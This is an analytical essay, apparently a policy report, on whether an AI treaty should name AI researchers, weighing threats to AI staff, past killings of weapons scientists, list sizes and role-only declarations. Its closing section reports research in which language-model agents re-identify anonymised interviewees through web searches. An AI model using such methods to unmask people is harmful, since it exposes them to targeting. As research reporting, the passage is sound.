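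The man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. California prosecutors also charged him with trying to kill Altman and a security guard (Barr, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, 2026). The state charges carry a possible sentence of 19 years to life (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

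The defendant pleaded not guilty. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In California, that hearing decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, so in July the allegations were still untested. The attack is well documented, but the motive is more open to dispute. The document discusses "our impending extinction" and reads like a political manifesto, but the defence says he had acute psychosis and that the district attorney has oversimplified the case.

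Barr also reports that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days later. Police arrested two people over the shots but released them without charge, and prosecutors were still deciding what to do, according to *How a fiery attack on Sam Altman's home unfolded*. The shooting is weak evidence of hostility to AI because there is no charge or known motive.

Compiling the list that Moreno-Gama allegedly carried did not require a treaty record, because chief executives, board members and large investors are public figures. The court papers do not mention any researchers on the list. Prosecutors say only that the addresses "purported" to belong to the people named, so some may have been wrong, but the attacker did find Altman's home. A declaration giving names and employers would have told him nothing new about Altman, but it could have given him many more people to look up.

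He also had no spy agency to steal a declaration for him. A lone attacker's chance of obtaining the list, *q*, is roughly the chance that someone publishes it, which is probably lower than the chance that a capable intelligence service gets a copy. But publication would give everyone with a grudge access to the list at once, raising *q* for all of them.

### Threats to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

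Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee through the doors into the lobby of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He showed a guard an envelope bearing a senior executive's name and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt and the police made no arrest. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) describe the incident, from records they saw, in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The incident is hard to classify because the man may have been making a threat, passing on a real tip or imagining the danger.

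In another case that month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin its employees' children as "punishment" for a theft he accused the company of. Ellis and colleagues also found records of San Francisco police responding to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those records are good evidence that people reported threats, but they cannot show how many of the people who made the threats meant to act.

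The number of threats seems to be rising. Liferaft, a company that monitors the web for corporate security departments, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centres in May 2026 as in late February, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian news report. Without the starting figure, that could mean dozens of threats or thousands. The period also includes the attack on Altman's home, which probably prompted a lot of angry talk by itself, and Liferaft sells protection against the threats it counts. An increase is still believable because police records also suggest one.

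Companies have responded by paying for guards. Il Post reports that nearly 40 percent of the largest technology companies disclosed spending on executive security in 2025, up from about 27 percent four years earlier. Some of this spending now covers managers known for their central role in building new AI systems, as well as chief executives. Engineers who are unknown outside their companies are unlikely to have guards, and until now they have had little reason to want them. If a declaration naming them leaked, an employer might suddenly have to protect hundreds of them.

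Some threats would exist without any list. The man who threatened the children of Anthropic's employees did not need to know who those employees were, and someone who wants to attack an AI company's staff at random can wait outside its office. A list is more useful to an attacker who blames particular people for what he fears and wants to find them away from a guarded building.

### Claims that Israel has killed AI specialists

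Iranian officials and state media say that Israel has begun killing AI researchers as well as nuclear scientists. They name two who died in the June 2025 war and a third who died in France in 2026.

There is little evidence about the two men killed in 2025. Majid Tajan Jari, an AI specialist, died after an explosion opposite his home. The Institute for Science and International Security found no known role for him in weapons work and could not tell whether he was a target. The other man was a 33-year-old engineer whose identity the Institute could not confirm. An Iranian government letter describes him as a "leading AI specialist and technology researcher".

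Neither man is among the eleven people Israel says it meant to kill. Israel was willing to publish those names, so the men's absence is some evidence that they were not targets, though not conclusive. Israel could justify killing a bomb designer much more easily than killing a specialist in image recognition, and might not have admitted to targeting the specialist.

The third man, Ali Ehsanian, had a doctorate from Sorbonne University on machine learning for wireless networks and had worked with Iran's Defence Ministry during his military service. He died in Nice in the spring of 2026. In a June article for Press TV, *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France*, Ramazani (2026) wrote that "all evidence points to" Mossad, but later conceded that "definitive public evidence remains limited".

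Ramazani's evidence is circumstantial. Ehsanian died during a war with Israel, his research had military uses, he had worked with the ministry, and Iranian officials had described earlier assassinations in similar terms before blaming foreign intelligence services. The article does not give a cause of death, and all of this would also be true if he had died in an accident or an ordinary crime.

Even the date of Ehsanian's death is uncertain. Ramazani gives 28 March, while Iran's foreign ministry spokesman gave 13 or 14 April. The body reached Iran on 11 June. Ramazani calls this nearly six weeks after the death, but it was almost eleven weeks after his own date and about eight weeks after the ministry's. A ceasefire began in early April, so the argument from wartime timing is weaker if the ministry is right, although fighting continued on and off. The spokesman also linked the case to two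 other killings of Iranians in France and spoke of racism as well as terrorism. A racist murder would be unrelated to Ehsanian's research.

According to Ramazani, French police had not publicly named Ehsanian or confirmed a homicide investigation, and prosecutors had announced no suspects or charges. Bar (2026) reports in the *Israel Hayom* article *Iranian AI pioneer killed, Tehran blames Mossad* that French police called the case unsolved and did not rule out murder. Both accounts may be accurate if the police answered a reporter's question without making a formal announcement. Ynetnews (2026) found nothing to verify the accusation beyond reports that Ehsanian had died and that his body had been returned home.

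Ehsanian's death is best treated as unexplained. Israel has killed Iranian scientists before, so suspicion of Israel isn't absurd, but there is no good evidence yet that any state has chosen a victim for their skill in AI. A researcher from a country at war might still reasonably worry. Ehsanian's papers and European research grant were public, and he lived abroad, where Iran's bodyguards could not protect him.

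### Chinese limits on travel

China's government has reportedly tried to keep its leading AI specialists away from foreign governments. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that the United States might detain an executive as leverage. In a similar case in 2018, Canada arrested the finance chief of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, at American request.

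In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had handed over their passports and could not travel abroad freely. A year later the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators examined its sale to Meta. The Manus case was partly a dispute over the sale, so it may be weaker evidence about researchers in general than the DeepSeek report.

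All three reports relied largely on unnamed sources, but together they describe a government that treats some AI specialists as national assets. The restrictions they describe vary in severity. A warning against travel to the United States leaves a person free to go elsewhere, an employer who holds a worker's passport can stop most foreign trips, and an exit ban stops all of them.

Some of these measures may protect the people they restrict. A Chinese founder who stays at home cannot be arrested in an American airport, and foreign recruiters will find her harder to meet. But she will also find it much harder to leave a job or country she dislikes. The reports do not suggest that Chinese officials have threatened AI researchers the way Saddam Hussein's government frightened its weapons scientists, but they show that an official could punish a researcher mildly, by refusing her next trip, without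 threatening anyone's life.

Travel limits would also complicate inspections. If inspectors wanted to interview a Chinese researcher in a neutral country, she would need her government's permission to go, and officials would know who had asked for her. After the interview, the rule that travellers must report whom they met would give officials a reason to question her. An agreement could require China to let covered people attend such interviews, but this would achieve very little unless the agreement also exempted them from that questioning.

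If a personnel declaration required the Chinese government to list researchers with critical skills, officials might hold the passports of everyone on the list, including some who could previously travel.

### Offers from rival firms and foreign states

Rival companies approach AI researchers far more openly than spies do. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had spent months compiling a list of the most talented AI engineers and researchers, whom he then tried to hire. People in the industry called it "The List". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that month that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

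Zuckerberg's list named recruiting targets, and a job offer hardly harms the person who receives it. The researcher can decline it or use it to get a raise. The harm falls mostly on the employer, and sometimes on a government that would rather the person stayed. The episode also shows that a private company could identify the people it wanted without any government's help. A declaration would be most useful to recruiters looking for people who publish nothing.

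Approaches from foreign states are more dangerous to the person approached, because accepting one secretly can be a crime. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. While still at Google, he had taken a senior post at one Chinese start-up, founded another, and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. The case is a poor example of a state seeking out a particular person, because Ding did much of the approaching himself.

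Covert approaches that fail rarely become public. The target may not realise who is behind a friendly message about consulting work, and a company that finds out has little reason to announce it. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2023 that Chinese agents had secretly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That number shows how little effort each approach takes, but it covers many kinds of work and does not show how often AI researchers receive such messages.

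A list is easier to use for recruitment than for killing. Israel needed years of surveillance before it could kill about a dozen scientists at home, whereas a recruiter with a thousand names can write to all of them in an afternoon and wait for replies. A name, an employer and a line about the person's skills are enough to start. In the earlier formula, *n* may be higher for recruitment than for killing, because a recruiter can use even an incomplete entry. The harm from recruitment is usually smaller, though, and people can generally refuse.

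Suspicion can hurt even people who refuse. If a foreign service obtained a declaration and contacted everyone on it, employers and police would have to work out who had answered. Researchers with relatives in that service's country would probably face the hardest questions, even if they had reported the message immediately.

### How AI work differs from nuclear weapons work

Most leading AI researchers work for private firms and live ordinary lives in big cities, and many are publicly known because they sign papers and speak at conferences. They could be easier to find and approach than Iran's nuclear scientists, who worked for a state that hid or guarded many of them.

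AI researchers are easy to find, but that does not make them attractive targets for a hostile state. Israel was already in open conflict with Iran and believed that a small group of veterans held knowledge Iran would struggle to replace. A state that killed engineers in California or Beijing would be attacking the citizens of a nuclear power, and would risk far more than Israel did. Knowledge of AI is also spread over many firms and countries, so the killings might do little to slow a rival. Data centres and chip factories are harder to replace quickly than most engineers, and they stay in one place.

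This comparison could change. If one company were close to a system that would give its country a decisive military advantage, a rival might take risks that now look absurd to delay it by even a few months. A war would also remove some of the political consequences of an attack, as it did for Israel in 2025. Private attackers, unlike states, don't have to worry about retaliation or whether the victim's colleagues can continue the work.

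Without state protection, the employees named in a declaration would also bear the harm from its mistakes. OpenAI can guard its chief executive, but neither it nor the police could easily protect several thousand employees as Iran protected its surviving scientists. A state that declares private employees to inspectors would expose people whose protection it has so far left to their employers.

### Whether automated research makes one person matter less

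AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a project may depend less on any one scientist than it used to. A simple model helps to show when this is true. Suppose a project has H equally skilled people and uses an amount M of work by AI systems, and that its rate of progress is

R = H^α × M^(1−α)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly progress depends on human work. If the project loses one person and the AI systems carry on as before, its progress falls by a fraction of about α/H.

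Automation lowers α, the project's dependence on human work, which makes each person less important. But it may also let the company run the project with fewer people, which lowers H and makes each remaining person more important. In a hypothetical project with 1,000 researchers and an α of 0.8, losing one researcher slows the work by about 0.08 percent. If automation cuts α to 0.2 and the team shrinks to 500, losing one slows it by only 0.04 percent. If the team shrinks to 100 instead, the figure is 0.2 percent, more than twice the original. In the model, a person becomes more valuable as a target if the team shrinks proportionally more than α does.

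The value of killing any one researcher will probably fall. A company can replace some of a dead engineer's work by running more AI agents, which the formula leaves out. Much of what she knew will also be in code, experiment records and instructions that the agents can read. Iran's veteran scientists had decades of experience that their organisation may never have written down, whereas a project staffed largely by AI systems has to write its plans in a form those systems can use.

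People in a small team differ in skill, and the few who remain may be there because machines cannot yet do their jobs. They might choose which problems thousands of agents work on, notice when the results are wrong, or decide whether a new system is safe to use. Replacing such a person could take months, even if replacing an ordinary programmer takes a day. When progress is fast, a delay of months matters more than it would in a slow nuclear programme. Such people probably exist, but it is hard for anyone outside the companies to tell how many.

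Killing an engineer gains a foreign intelligence service only some delay, but recruiting or blackmailing her might get it a copy of the model or a way to alter what the company's AI agents are doing. Automation could make such access more valuable and her own research less valuable. Her value to a spy would then depend more on her passwords and permissions than on her talent, and the company could reduce that value by requiring two people to approve any sensitive action.

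Private attackers are unlikely to make any of these calculations. The document found after the attack on Altman's home was about executives and investors, whom a company can replace without stopping its research. Il Post attributes much of the hostility to fears about jobs, the environment and social stability. Automation could add to those fears even while making individual researchers easier to replace.

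A government deciding whom to declare might therefore find that the scientists with the most impressive publications matter less each year, while a little-known administrator who controls access to the models matters more. Both inspectors and spies would have good reason to ask about that administrator.

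## What counts of attacks suggest about how many people to list

A government that declared its AI experts by name would have to decide how many to list. Researchers have counted attacks on weapons scientists going back to the Second World War. These cases give some idea of whom attackers look for, but they are a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

### Nearly 100 cases since 1944

For a book, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, their June 2025 article for Georgia Tech, summarises the collection. At least four states have targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried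 out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union were responsible for others. The article names four of the programmes: Nazi Germany's, which was the first to be targeted, and those of Egypt, Iraq and Iran, whose scientists have been the most frequent targets since 1950.

The definition is broad, so the total is much higher than the number of deaths. A physicist captured by Allied troops in Germany and a man killed by a car bomb in Tehran each count as one case. NDISC, the security studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, reports that Whitlark gave a count of 48 killings in a talk there. She said that 48 is a small number if killing scientists works and a large one if it doesn't.

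Other physicists first suggested acting against Werner Heisenberg, whom the American agent Moe Berg nearly shot in Zurich in 1944. Tobey recounts that in the autumn of 1942 Victor Weisskopf, after talking to Hans Bethe, a colleague on the American bomb project, wrote to Robert Oppenheimer proposing to kidnap Heisenberg in Switzerland. Officials ignored the idea at first. In September 1943 Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark with a rough sketch that Heisenberg had given him. It probably showed a reactor, but Bohr thought it showed a bomb. That December he persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that Germany was building a bomb, although Oppenheimer had assured Groves that the sketch did not show a workable weapon. By February 1944 American officers were planning to seize Heisenberg, parachute with him into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine, and to kill him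 if the Germans were about to catch them.

In 1962 Mossad began Operation Damocles, a campaign against the Germans who were helping Egypt build rockets. It killed Heinz Krug, whose company bought parts for the Egyptians, and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert who had worked on Germany's wartime V-2 rocket. It reportedly sent warnings to other scientists. In June 1980 an attacker who was never identified beat Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear programme, to death in a Paris hotel room. That year, according to Jordan and Whitlark, Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, to frighten Europeans away from working for Iraq.

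Krug bought parts and Fiorelli worked for a foreign supplier, so a declaration of Egypt's or Iraq's own researchers would have included neither. In AI, the equivalents might be the people who obtain chips or build data centres. Most attacks in the collection were fairly cheap and simple, using gunmen or car bombs, so a state would not need Israel's resources to copy them.

### What the counts leave out

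Any count of secret operations is incomplete. If a stranger quietly warns an engineer to change jobs and the engineer does, probably nobody else will hear of it. Killings are harder to hide, but a government may prefer to call a killing an accident, and an attacker can make it look like one.

Doreen Horschig, a political scientist, has compiled a smaller dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2023. In her summary, assassination was the most common method, ahead of airstrikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and drone strikes (Horschig 2024, *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*). That ranking covers only the attacks that outsiders know about. She also finds that other countries' reactions depend on whether the target complains, and are mostly verbal condemnation even then. If the victim's government says nothing, researchers may find very little.

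The opposite error is to count deaths that no foreign state caused. Jordan and Whitlark say attackers killed ten scientists from the Iranian programme between 2007 and June 2025, while the Institute for Science and International Security counts six. The gap may come from 2022, when four more Iranian officials died in unexplained circumstances. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* mentions these deaths and says the circumstances made people suspect Israel. Two of the four, Ayoob Entezari and Kamran Aghamolaei, were scientists at a military research centre who fell ill and died in May.

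Six and four add up to ten, though this could be a coincidence. The 2022 deaths also affect who appears to be in danger. Horschig reports suspicions that Israel had begun to kill junior scientists as well as senior ones, but if Entezari and Aghamolaei died of ordinary illnesses, most of the support for those suspicions disappears.

### The American alarm of 2026

In February 2026 William Neil McCasland, a retired US Air Force general who once had access to secret programmes, walked out of his home in New Mexico and disappeared. People on social media began looking for similar cases. By April they had a list of ten or eleven dead or missing "scientists", and the list soon grew. President Trump said he hoped it was a coincidence. The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into what it called "unconfirmed public reporting", according to its *Comer & Burlison Seek Information on Missing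 Nuclear and Rocket Scientists*.

The killings in Iran made it easier to believe that American scientists were being targeted. EurAsian Times' *11 U.S. Nuclear & Aerospace Scientists Dead or Missing* (2026) opened with Israel's campaign and asked whether American experts were becoming targets too. It argued that the official inquiries showed this was no longer a conspiracy theory. But officials had started those inquiries because of the public speculation, so the inquiries were not independent evidence of targeting.

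In *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists*, written for the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) looked into 14 of the names. They included an administrative assistant, a construction foreman and a man who looked after government property. The cases went back to 2021, and she found no evidence for the claim in some posts that nearly all of the people had worked together. One woman had vanished on a hike. Nuno Loureiro, a plasma physicist at MIT, was killed by a man who had studied with him in Portugal and who also shot students at Brown University. The astronomer Carl Grillmair was shot at his home, and the police arrested a suspect who apparently did not know him.

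That April, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Fox News that he doubted all the cases were connected and promised a final report "in short order". The bureau does not seem to have published one. IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link in Cases of Missing And Dead* reports that the bureau had found no evidence of organised wrongdoing but was still looking. Some of the disappearances remain unexplained, but nothing known about them points to a foreign state.

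The list looked alarming mainly because its compilers had so many people to choose from. The science writer Mick West estimated that more than 700,000 Americans had top-secret clearances in the aerospace and nuclear sectors. At normal rates, about 250 of them would have died by murder or suicide over the period, and thousands more from natural causes. Someone who searches a group that large after the fact and counts any death or disappearance that seems odd can easily find a dozen. People in Britain compiled a similar list in the 1980s from 25 deaths among scientists and engineers linked to the defence company GEC-Marconi.

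Jordan and Whitlark also assembled their cases after the events. Their definition is stricter because it requires that a state was trying to stop a weapons programme, but someone still has to judge whether a death in a hotel room meets it.

A declaration drawn up in advance would allow a fairer test, because an inspectorate could compare deaths among listed people with deaths among similar colleagues who are not listed. It would also cause some false alarms. If two in every thousand working-age people die each year, about four people on a register of 2,000 would die of ordinary causes in a typical year, and each death could be mistaken for a killing by someone who had read the register.

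### Whether killing scientists slows a programme

Tobey thinks assassination can delay a nuclear weapons programme but not stop it. Such programmes depend on hundreds of important people, and a country with enough scientists to start one can probably survive the loss of several. Tobey argues that even if Groves had died during the war, the US Army would very likely have found another forceful manager. Killings would also make the surviving scientists take secrecy more seriously, which makes the programme harder to watch. Jordan and Whitlark are also sceptical, and think killings may even increase a state's desire for nuclear weapons, since the dead become martyrs and the public rallies to the government.

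Iraq offers a partial test. In 1980 El-Meshad, the head of its nuclear programme, was killed, and a bomber targeted one of its Italian suppliers. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor. *Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the air raid prompted Iraq to start a new, secret weapons programme. The raid also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later the country was close to being able to build a bomb. This evidence is about bombing a reactor, and nobody can tell what El-Meshad's death contributed, except that it plainly did not end Iraq's interest in nuclear work.

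The Institute for Science and International Security accepts that the earlier killings in Iran caused only temporary disruption. It argues that the losses of June 2025 were different because Israel killed many experts at once while also threatening their possible successors and destroying equipment and records. The Institute thinks that in such a secretive programme, probably only a few people knew the latest work and how all the parts were meant to fit together. Iranian officials said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, said that the gap could be filled but that it would take time.

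In *We'll Go No More Enriching*, a 2026 essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the defense analyst Dino Garner writes that Israeli intelligence had concluded years earlier that possibly fewer than forty people knew enough to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. Later in the essay, he puts the number at "perhaps a dozen". He adds that, as far as anyone knows, none of what the dead men had learned survived in writing. But he concedes that Iran could try to build a cruder type of bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another and would depend much less on their skills.

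The claim about writing is hard to reconcile with the Amad minutes, which the Institute quotes. In 2003 Tehranchi told the other leaders to document everything they had done, and Alimohammadi wanted the records collected so that the work would not be left unfinished. Israel stole a large archive of these papers in 2018 and destroyed a copy in 2025, so the programme clearly wrote a great deal down. Documents from 2003 would not contain what Iran learned later, though, and even good notes are a poor substitute for someone who has run the experiments.

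The Institute published its study three weeks after the war, too early to observe any recovery. The Israeli experts later said that a new generation had taken over the dead men's roles, but the new people may be less able. Killing a few scientists over a decade probably achieved little, and killing eleven in less than two weeks while also destroying their laboratories probably set Iran back further. Since the killings and the bombing happened together, the bombing may account for most of the delay.

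A covered person's safety depends more on whether attackers believe killing scientists works than on whether it does. If Tobey is right that it rarely works, this protects covered people only from governments that agree with him. He also points out that when a government fears annihilation, doing something nearly always looks better than doing nothing, even if the intelligence is doubtful.

### Whom attackers choose

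In June 2025 Israel had the time and the intelligence to choose its victims carefully, and it chose veteran scientists. Six of the eleven men on its list had been senior managers, and their average age was 60. Based on the birth years the Institute gives, the youngest was about 47 and eight were in their late fifties or sixties.

Several of them were young when they first did weapons work. Sedighi Saber and Hashemitabar were born in 1974 and Feghhi in 1978, so none of the three had turned 30 when the Amad Plan, which they had all reportedly worked on, wound down in 2003. Sedighi Saber was still a doctoral student in 2006, and Feghhi finished his doctorate in 2008. If Iran had declared only its senior weapons scientists in 2003, its list would probably have left out all three.

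Tobey also considers seniority a poor guide to a person's importance. As a programme matures, it may need engineers more than scientists, and the technicians who run the machines may be the hardest to replace. A person's importance can also fall. Bethe said in 1993 that kidnapping Heisenberg might have made some sense in 1942 but made none by 1944, when it was fairly clear that little was happening in Germany.

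Inspectors and assassins may therefore want somewhat different lists. Israel's planners targeted people with long experience and authority over others, whereas an inspector looking for a secret project would also want to know about a capable 28-year-old who has just left a university. But this difference is not reliable, because Israel had already begun targeting junior people if the suspicions about 2022 are correct, and a fast-moving field like AI has few veterans. A list of AI experts would also need frequent updates, and a spy who obtained two successive versions could see who had recently become important.

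### Short lists and long lists

Estimates of how many people could build a frontier AI model vary enormously, depending on what those people must be able to do. The lowest comes from David Luan, who was running Amazon's AGI research lab when he put the number at "sub-150" in a 2025 interview. He counted only people he would trust with the very expensive computing power such a model needs. A note to *Article IX* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two leaders of MIRI, cites his estimate. The figure is one employer's guess about whom he would put in charge, and far more people could do useful work under them.

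The credits of six AI models or model families alone contain 2,708 names, although many of those people could not run a project themselves. Scher puts the number of researchers worth watching between thousands and tens of millions. For worked examples, 10,000 capable people is a reasonable assumption, but nobody seems to have measured the actual number.

Estimates for Iran's weapons programme vary in a similar way. Garner refers to fewer than forty people with the essential knowledge, Israeli analysts started from about 100 names, the State Department put SPND's staff at up to 1,500, and Jordan and Whitlark think thousands more scientists may be working in the country. These figures could all be roughly right, because each covers a different group of people.

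A short list puts fewer people at risk but marks them as important. Suppose an attacker steals a list and can kill ten people, but doesn't know which of the people on it are important. With 150 names, each person's chance of being a victim is 10 in 150, or about 7 percent. With 2,000 names, it falls to half a percent, but ten people still die. The longer list mostly moves the danger from important people to less important ones, who might reasonably object to being used to protect others. It could still save lives overall if the attacker saw no point in killing ten people who probably included no one vital.

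This protection works only if the attacker cannot rank the names. Israel's analysts could rank them in Iran, where eleven of the roughly 100 people on their list died, or 11 percent. If the analysts had started with all 1,500 SPND staff, the average risk would have been 0.7 percent, but Israel would presumably have killed the same eleven men after a longer search. Job titles, publications and patents would also help an attacker sort a register of AI researchers. A long list would therefore offer more protection against a poorly informed attacker than against a first-rate intelligence service.

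Listing more people hardly protects each of them from recruitment attempts or threats. A foreign intelligence service can message 2,000 people almost as easily as 150, and so could someone who wants to frighten AI researchers. The number of people the service approaches will grow roughly in line with the length of the list.

### The chance of spotting a secret team

Leaving people off a list makes it easier to hire them in secret. Suppose a country has N capable experts, of whom L are on the list, and a secret project hires m of them at random. The chance that any one recruit is unlisted is 1 − L/N. If the team is small compared with the pool, the chance that it includes at least one listed person is about

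1 − (1 − L/N)^m

If a list is drawn at random from 10,000 experts, the chance that it names at least one member of a team of 50 is 53 percent for a list of 150 and almost 100 percent for a list of 2,000.

Inspectors will detect that a listed person has joined the team only if they see that she has stopped working where she is declared to work and that the explanation for her absence is false. If they detect a fraction d of the listed people who join, L/N in the formula becomes dL/N. The last column of the table assumes that d is 0.3.

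| People listed (of 10,000) | Team of 50 includes a listed person | Team of 10 includes a listed person | Inspectors notice someone missing from the team of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 53% | 14% | 20% |
| 450 | 90% | 37% | 49% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | 95% |

If inspectors never missed anyone, listing more than about 450 names would add little for a team of 50. Real inspectors do miss people, so the longer list helps much more, because it gives them about ten chances to notice someone instead of two. Small teams are hard to catch with any short list, which matters if AI systems take over enough of the work for ten people to run a project. The number of capable experts also makes a big difference. If there are 50,000, a list of 150 has only a 14 percent chance of including anyone on a team of 50.

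Real recruitment would not be random, however, and that matters more than the length of the list. The host state wrote the declaration, so it knows whom to avoid. Suppose its recruiters are only a tenth as likely to choose a listed expert as an unlisted one. The chance that a team of 50 includes someone from a list of 150 then drops from 53 percent to 7 percent. Even with a list of 2,000, the chance would fall to 71 percent. A state that avoided listed people completely would never be caught this way, and with 2,000 names on the list it would still have 8,000 other experts to hire.

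But the project may need particular people. If recruiters were ten times as likely to choose each of the 150 as anyone else, because those 150 were the best, the chance would rise to 99.9 percent. If Luan's guess is right, a government that refused to use any of them would be entrusting an extremely expensive project to people he would not trust with it. Inspectors would gain something even if the government avoided all 150, because the secret project would be slower or more likely to fail.

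Recruiters also tend to hire people who know one another. The Institute for Science and International Security describes an Iranian planning effort in the 1990s that involved more than 200 experts, including Fakhrizadeh, Abbasi-Davani, Alimohammadi and Shahriari, who all later became leaders of the Amad Plan or its successors. When colleagues move together, a list that covers whole laboratories will include either many of the team or none. If a team of 50 consists of five groups of ten colleagues, and each group is either entirely listed or entirely unlisted, the chance that the team includes someone on a list of 150 is again about 7 percent, the same as for a team of five random strangers.

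Iran also gave its weapons scientists ordinary jobs, usually at universities, that would have satisfied many inspectors. When the leaders of the Amad Plan reorganised it in 2003, they split the work into open and secret parts, and Tehranchi told them that each sub-project would supervise both. An inspector who checked whether a listed professor still taught his classes would have found that he did. Such cover lowers d in the formula, and a longer list only partly makes up for this, because every listed person may have the same sort of cover.

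Students were another source of recruits. In 2016 an institute with the same address and telephone number as SPND signed an agreement with a branch of Islamic Azad University in Tehran. The two would do joint research, and the university would help the institute recruit postgraduates. Few of those students would have appeared on any list of established experts. An AI declaration could cover some of these recruits by including everyone who had recently finished a relevant doctorate, but it would then list thousands of people in their twenties, most of whom would never work on anything dangerous.

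## Whether declaring roles without names hides anyone

A government that does not want to name its AI experts could declare their roles instead. For one laboratory, it might report four people who have led large training runs, eleven who write the software that links thousands of chips, and thirty who prepare data. Existing arms control treaties are closer to this kind of declaration than to a list of names. But outsiders can often work out who fills a post, and AI has made that easy.

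### What inspectors would lose

Without names, inspectors could not choose whom to interview, and they might not be sure that the person management sent was one of the four who had led training runs. If one of those four left for a secret project and the laboratory promoted a less able colleague to her post, the declared number would still be four.

Double counting would also be hard to detect. An engineer who splits his week between two laboratories might appear in both declarations. If each laboratory declares 40 engineers, the true total could be anything from 40 to 80. A dishonest government could move ten people to a secret site and keep the declared total unchanged by counting ten others twice. To catch this, inspectors would have to match people across payrolls, which requires names or at least a code for each person.

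### What existing treaties ask for

The closest precedent is a set of forms that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to fill in every year. The convention bans germ weapons but allows research on defences against them. It has no inspectorate; instead, governments send one another details of their defence work. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* include a form for each laboratory that devotes a substantial share of its resources to this work.

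On that form, a government gives the laboratory's address, its floor area at each level of biological containment and its total staff. It divides the staff into military and civilian, and again into scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support workers. It also lists the scientists' and engineers' scientific disciplines and the approximate number of contractors. The staff total includes anyone contracted full time for more than six months, so a long-term contractor could be counted in both figures.

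The government must attach a list of the laboratory's public papers from the previous twelve months, with their authors, although the form has no box for a staff list. If a laboratory declares eight scientists and its papers have eleven authors, a reader knows how many scientists work there and has eleven candidates for who they are, though some authors may work elsewhere. The papers were already public, but the form gathers them in one place and ties them to a defence laboratory.

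The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, but its members declare even less about people. The treaty text published by the OPCW, its inspection body, requires a member to give the location, nature and general scope of any facility used mainly to develop chemical weapons since 1946. For ordinary chemical plants above certain sizes, the member gives the owner, address, main activities and relevant chemicals. None of these entries includes a headcount.

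Inspectors meet the staff when they arrive and may interview "any facility personnel", but representatives of the inspected state are present and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the state in writing. Inspectors have some choice of interviewee because they can point to the person running the equipment. However, plants that make chemicals on the treaty's third and least restrictive list get five days' notice, which is long enough to send an engineer on leave to prevent an interview.

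The chemical treaty can work without names partly because its inspectors check tanks, pipes and quantities of chemicals at a known address. An AI engineer can run an experiment in a distant data centre from home, so inspectors who visited her laboratory might never see her.

### Finding the person behind a description

*Re-identification* means working out who a person is from a record without their name. In the 1990s the American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found a well-known patient's file by matching the date of birth, sex and postcode in nameless hospital records with a city's voter roll. In 2000 she used census data to estimate that the same three facts single out about 87 percent of Americans. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite her estimate when they introduce their own experiments with language models in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

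The *anonymity set* of an unnamed record is the group of people it could describe. Sweeney estimated that for most Americans this set had only one member. Lermen and colleagues point out that a random guess between two candidates is right about half the time, while picking the right person from 10,000 takes a much stronger attacker. An entry in a role-level declaration starts with a small anonymity set because it gives the employer.

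Sweeney worked with tables of data, but language models can work from ordinary prose. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 125 interviews with scientists and used a model to pick out the 24 that mentioned published work. An AI agent then searched the web for publications that matched each account. Li checked the strongest matches by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

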